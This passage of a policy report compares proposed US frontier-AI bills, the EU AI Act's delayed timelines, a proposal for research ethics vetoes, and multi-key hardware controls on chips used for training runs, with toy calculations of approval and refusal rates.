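A federal law could weaken the existing controls. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it would be without a new law.

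### Three bills with a power to block

By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a transaction veto by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison below follows Hashim and colleagues, except for the last column, which is an inference from their description.

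| Bill | Who tests the model | Federal standards or approval | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | No binding safety standards | The developer can release |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | No release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the company | Binding safety standards | The developer can probably release a model that meets the standards |

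The effect of a staff shortage depends on the last column. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a federal gate is binding only to the extent that the reviewing agency has the people and tools to keep up with releases. An overstretched regulator would let models through with little scrutiny under FRONTIER but delay them under MONITOR, as BIS delayed chip licences.

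However, the queue should be much shorter than the one at BIS. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every month, the regulator would face 60 cases a year, compared with about 30,500 export applications in 2025. Each case would be harder, but with so few, the government could test every model itself. The institute thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

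The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest. Its evaluators would test models before both internal use and release. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues say this power would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and says it can adapt as the technology changes.

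Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would begin almost at once. If the President signed it in January 2027, most of its measures would begin in July 2028. A delay that long can matter more than the number of people who had to agree to a rule.

Leaving the states free to go further creates a burden that depends on what they require. Three more publication requirements would mean more paperwork. If three states each added a veto over release, a nationwide launch would need four approvals, and at the error rates used earlier for chip reviewers, 34 percent of harmless models would be denied at least one. No state requires such approval now, and a developer refused by one state might release the model everywhere else.

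### The European Union's two tracks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides oversight among more bodies than any American law does. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them and, if necessary, require them to restrict or withdraw a model. This transaction veto applies after release, so it suits hosted models better than downloadable ones.

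National authorities supervise most high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. Companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, but outside assessors, called notified bodies, examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices.

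A company can usually choose its notified body, so it needs approval from only one assessor, not all of them. To limit forum shopping, the Act requires applicants to declare that they have not filed the same application with another notified body, and requires each body to tell the others about approvals it has refused.

| Step | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 |
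| Technical standards | April 2025 | Mostly unfinished a year later |
| Governments name their national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Many missed the date |
| Rules for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 amendments made the last two changes. The rules for general-purpose models, which have one supervisor, began on time in August 2025, while the rules that relied on standards bodies and 27 national governments slipped by a year or more. The number of bodies may not explain the difference, because the high-risk rules could start without every national authority's consent. The Commission's main justification for postponing them was that the standards were missing, so companies would have had to guess how to comply. For general-purpose models, the code of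 practice took the place of a standard, and it was only ten weeks late.

Missing standards explain most of why the rules weren't ready, but they didn't make postponement inevitable, because the Act lets the Commission write substitute specifications when the standards bodies don't deliver. Lobbying probably influenced the decision to move the deadline instead. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at the time, then proposed a postponement in November. The number of bodies involved is the weakest of the three explanations, although a standards committee that works by consensus contains many potential objectors.

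The EU's rule vetoes did not prevent the postponement. The original rules would have applied from August 2026 unless Parliament and the member governments both agreed to delay them, and they agreed in less than nine months. As in the spatial model, several veto players can move quickly when they all prefer the same direction, and here they all preferred that the restrictions apply later.

Overlapping rules also affect companies' internal policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as the AI Act and uses their computing thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI says it uses the *Preparedness Framework* where its own practice goes beyond the law. The two frameworks could reinforce each other, or staff could treat meeting the legal threshold as enough.

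### A proposal to give researchers a veto

Some researchers want to add more vetoes at an earlier stage. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that universities and companies produce many ethics statements about military uses of AI but give nobody the authority to refuse. They propose binding vetoes over the transfer and use of research when someone identifies a credible risk of weaponisation. Universities could write these into contracts, and funders could make them a condition of grants. People from affected communities would sit on the committees with the same voting power as technical experts.

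Their paper supports the idea with a toy model. Responsibility spreads over n actors, and the enforceable fraction is

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹/n,

where α is the chance that each additional actor coordinates with the rest. With their default values, α = 0.95 and n = 6, only 12.9 percent of responsibility is enforceable. Competition also discourages restraint. Each actor gains from being less restrained than its rivals, and the default values lead to an equilibrium in which everyone's restraint is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model then multiplies enforceability, restraint and the thoroughness of ethics reviews to get the share of harm prevented.

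Adding a veto sets ρ to 1 and raises restraint to whatever level the modeller chooses. The table assumes thorough reviews in every row and, in rows with a veto, a required restraint of 0.9. The last two rows relax the assumption that everyone obeys it.

| Arrangement | Enforceable fraction | Restraint | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics reviews without a veto | 12.9% | 0.15 | 1.9% |
| Veto, fully enforced | 100% | 0.9 | 90% |
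| Veto, half enforced | 50% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Veto, enforced no better than other duties | 12.9% | 0.9 | 11.6% |

The large benefit therefore comes from an assumption about enforcement, the thing most in doubt. The model also has no harmless projects, so a committee that refused everything would get a perfect score. Its results do match the experiment on AI agents in one respect. Both support giving someone clear responsibility over spreading it across a long chain, which is an argument for one strong veto rather than many overlapping ones.

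Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto. A defence contractor's allies might fill the committee and approve everything, or a rival research group might use the veto to block competitors. To guard against this, they propose triggers defined in advance, collective decisions, appeals and protection from retaliation. Appeals help when a captured committee refuses too much, but do little when it approves too much, unless outsiders can also appeal against approvals.

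Vetoes are also limited in scope. If one university refuses a military project, another can accept it, so vetoes at separate universities stop the project only if all of them refuse. A large funder's condition would cover all its grantees and be harder to avoid, but it would not bind a company using its own money.

### Consent built into chips

Hardware could in principle make a veto much harder to ignore. In one type of scheme, a large group of chips would train a model only after several governments had each supplied a digital key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes components that could support such a scheme. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could record what the chip does and control which other chips it communicates with, and its casing could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart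 estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could fit it to existing chips.

Capture and deadlock both depend on how many key holders must approve a training run. Suppose five key holders judge independently, and each approves 20 percent of dangerous runs and 90 percent of harmless ones. The last two columns show what happens if one holder gives the same answer for every run.

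| Keys needed | Dangerous runs approved | Harmless runs refused | Harmless runs refused if one holder always refuses | Dangerous runs approved if one holder always approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41.0% | 100% | 0.16% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 34.4% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 18.1% |

If all five holders must approve a run, four can still refuse when a developer has won over the fifth. But one hostile government can then stop everything, as Russia can stop additions to Wassenaar's lists. Requiring only three keys limits a hostile holder's power but gives less protection against a holder the developer has won over. Requiring four limits both problems, though a hostile holder would still block a third of harmless runs. These rates are invented, and the figures for dangerous runs would be much too low if the holders all relied on the developer's description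 of the run.

A time limit is another answer to deadlock. If a missing reply counted as consent after 30 days, as it does for the departments that review export licences, no veto holder could block a training run by staying silent. Holders could still refuse openly, though, and one too overworked to reply in time would let dangerous runs through.

Developers could also evade hardware controls. Scher and Thiergart warn that a secret training run could be spread over many smaller sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. One of the more promising countermeasures is to limit the speed of connections leaving each group of chips. A group of 128 chips could then run a model for users but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart reviewed still needed years of research, and all needed substantial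 political will. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips sooner, and whistleblowers could help, but these methods detect violations without physically preventing them.

The definition of a large run would also need regular revision. If training methods became four times as efficient each year, as in the earlier example, then in two years a run one-sixteenth the size of today's limit could produce a model as capable as one trained at the limit today. If changing the limit required every key holder's signature, the scheme would add a rule veto to its transaction veto, and any government that preferred the looser limit could keep it by doing nothing. Designers could require four keys for a training run and only three to lower the limit. But a government might be reluctant to join on those terms, since a majority of the others could then tighten the restrictions on its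 chips.
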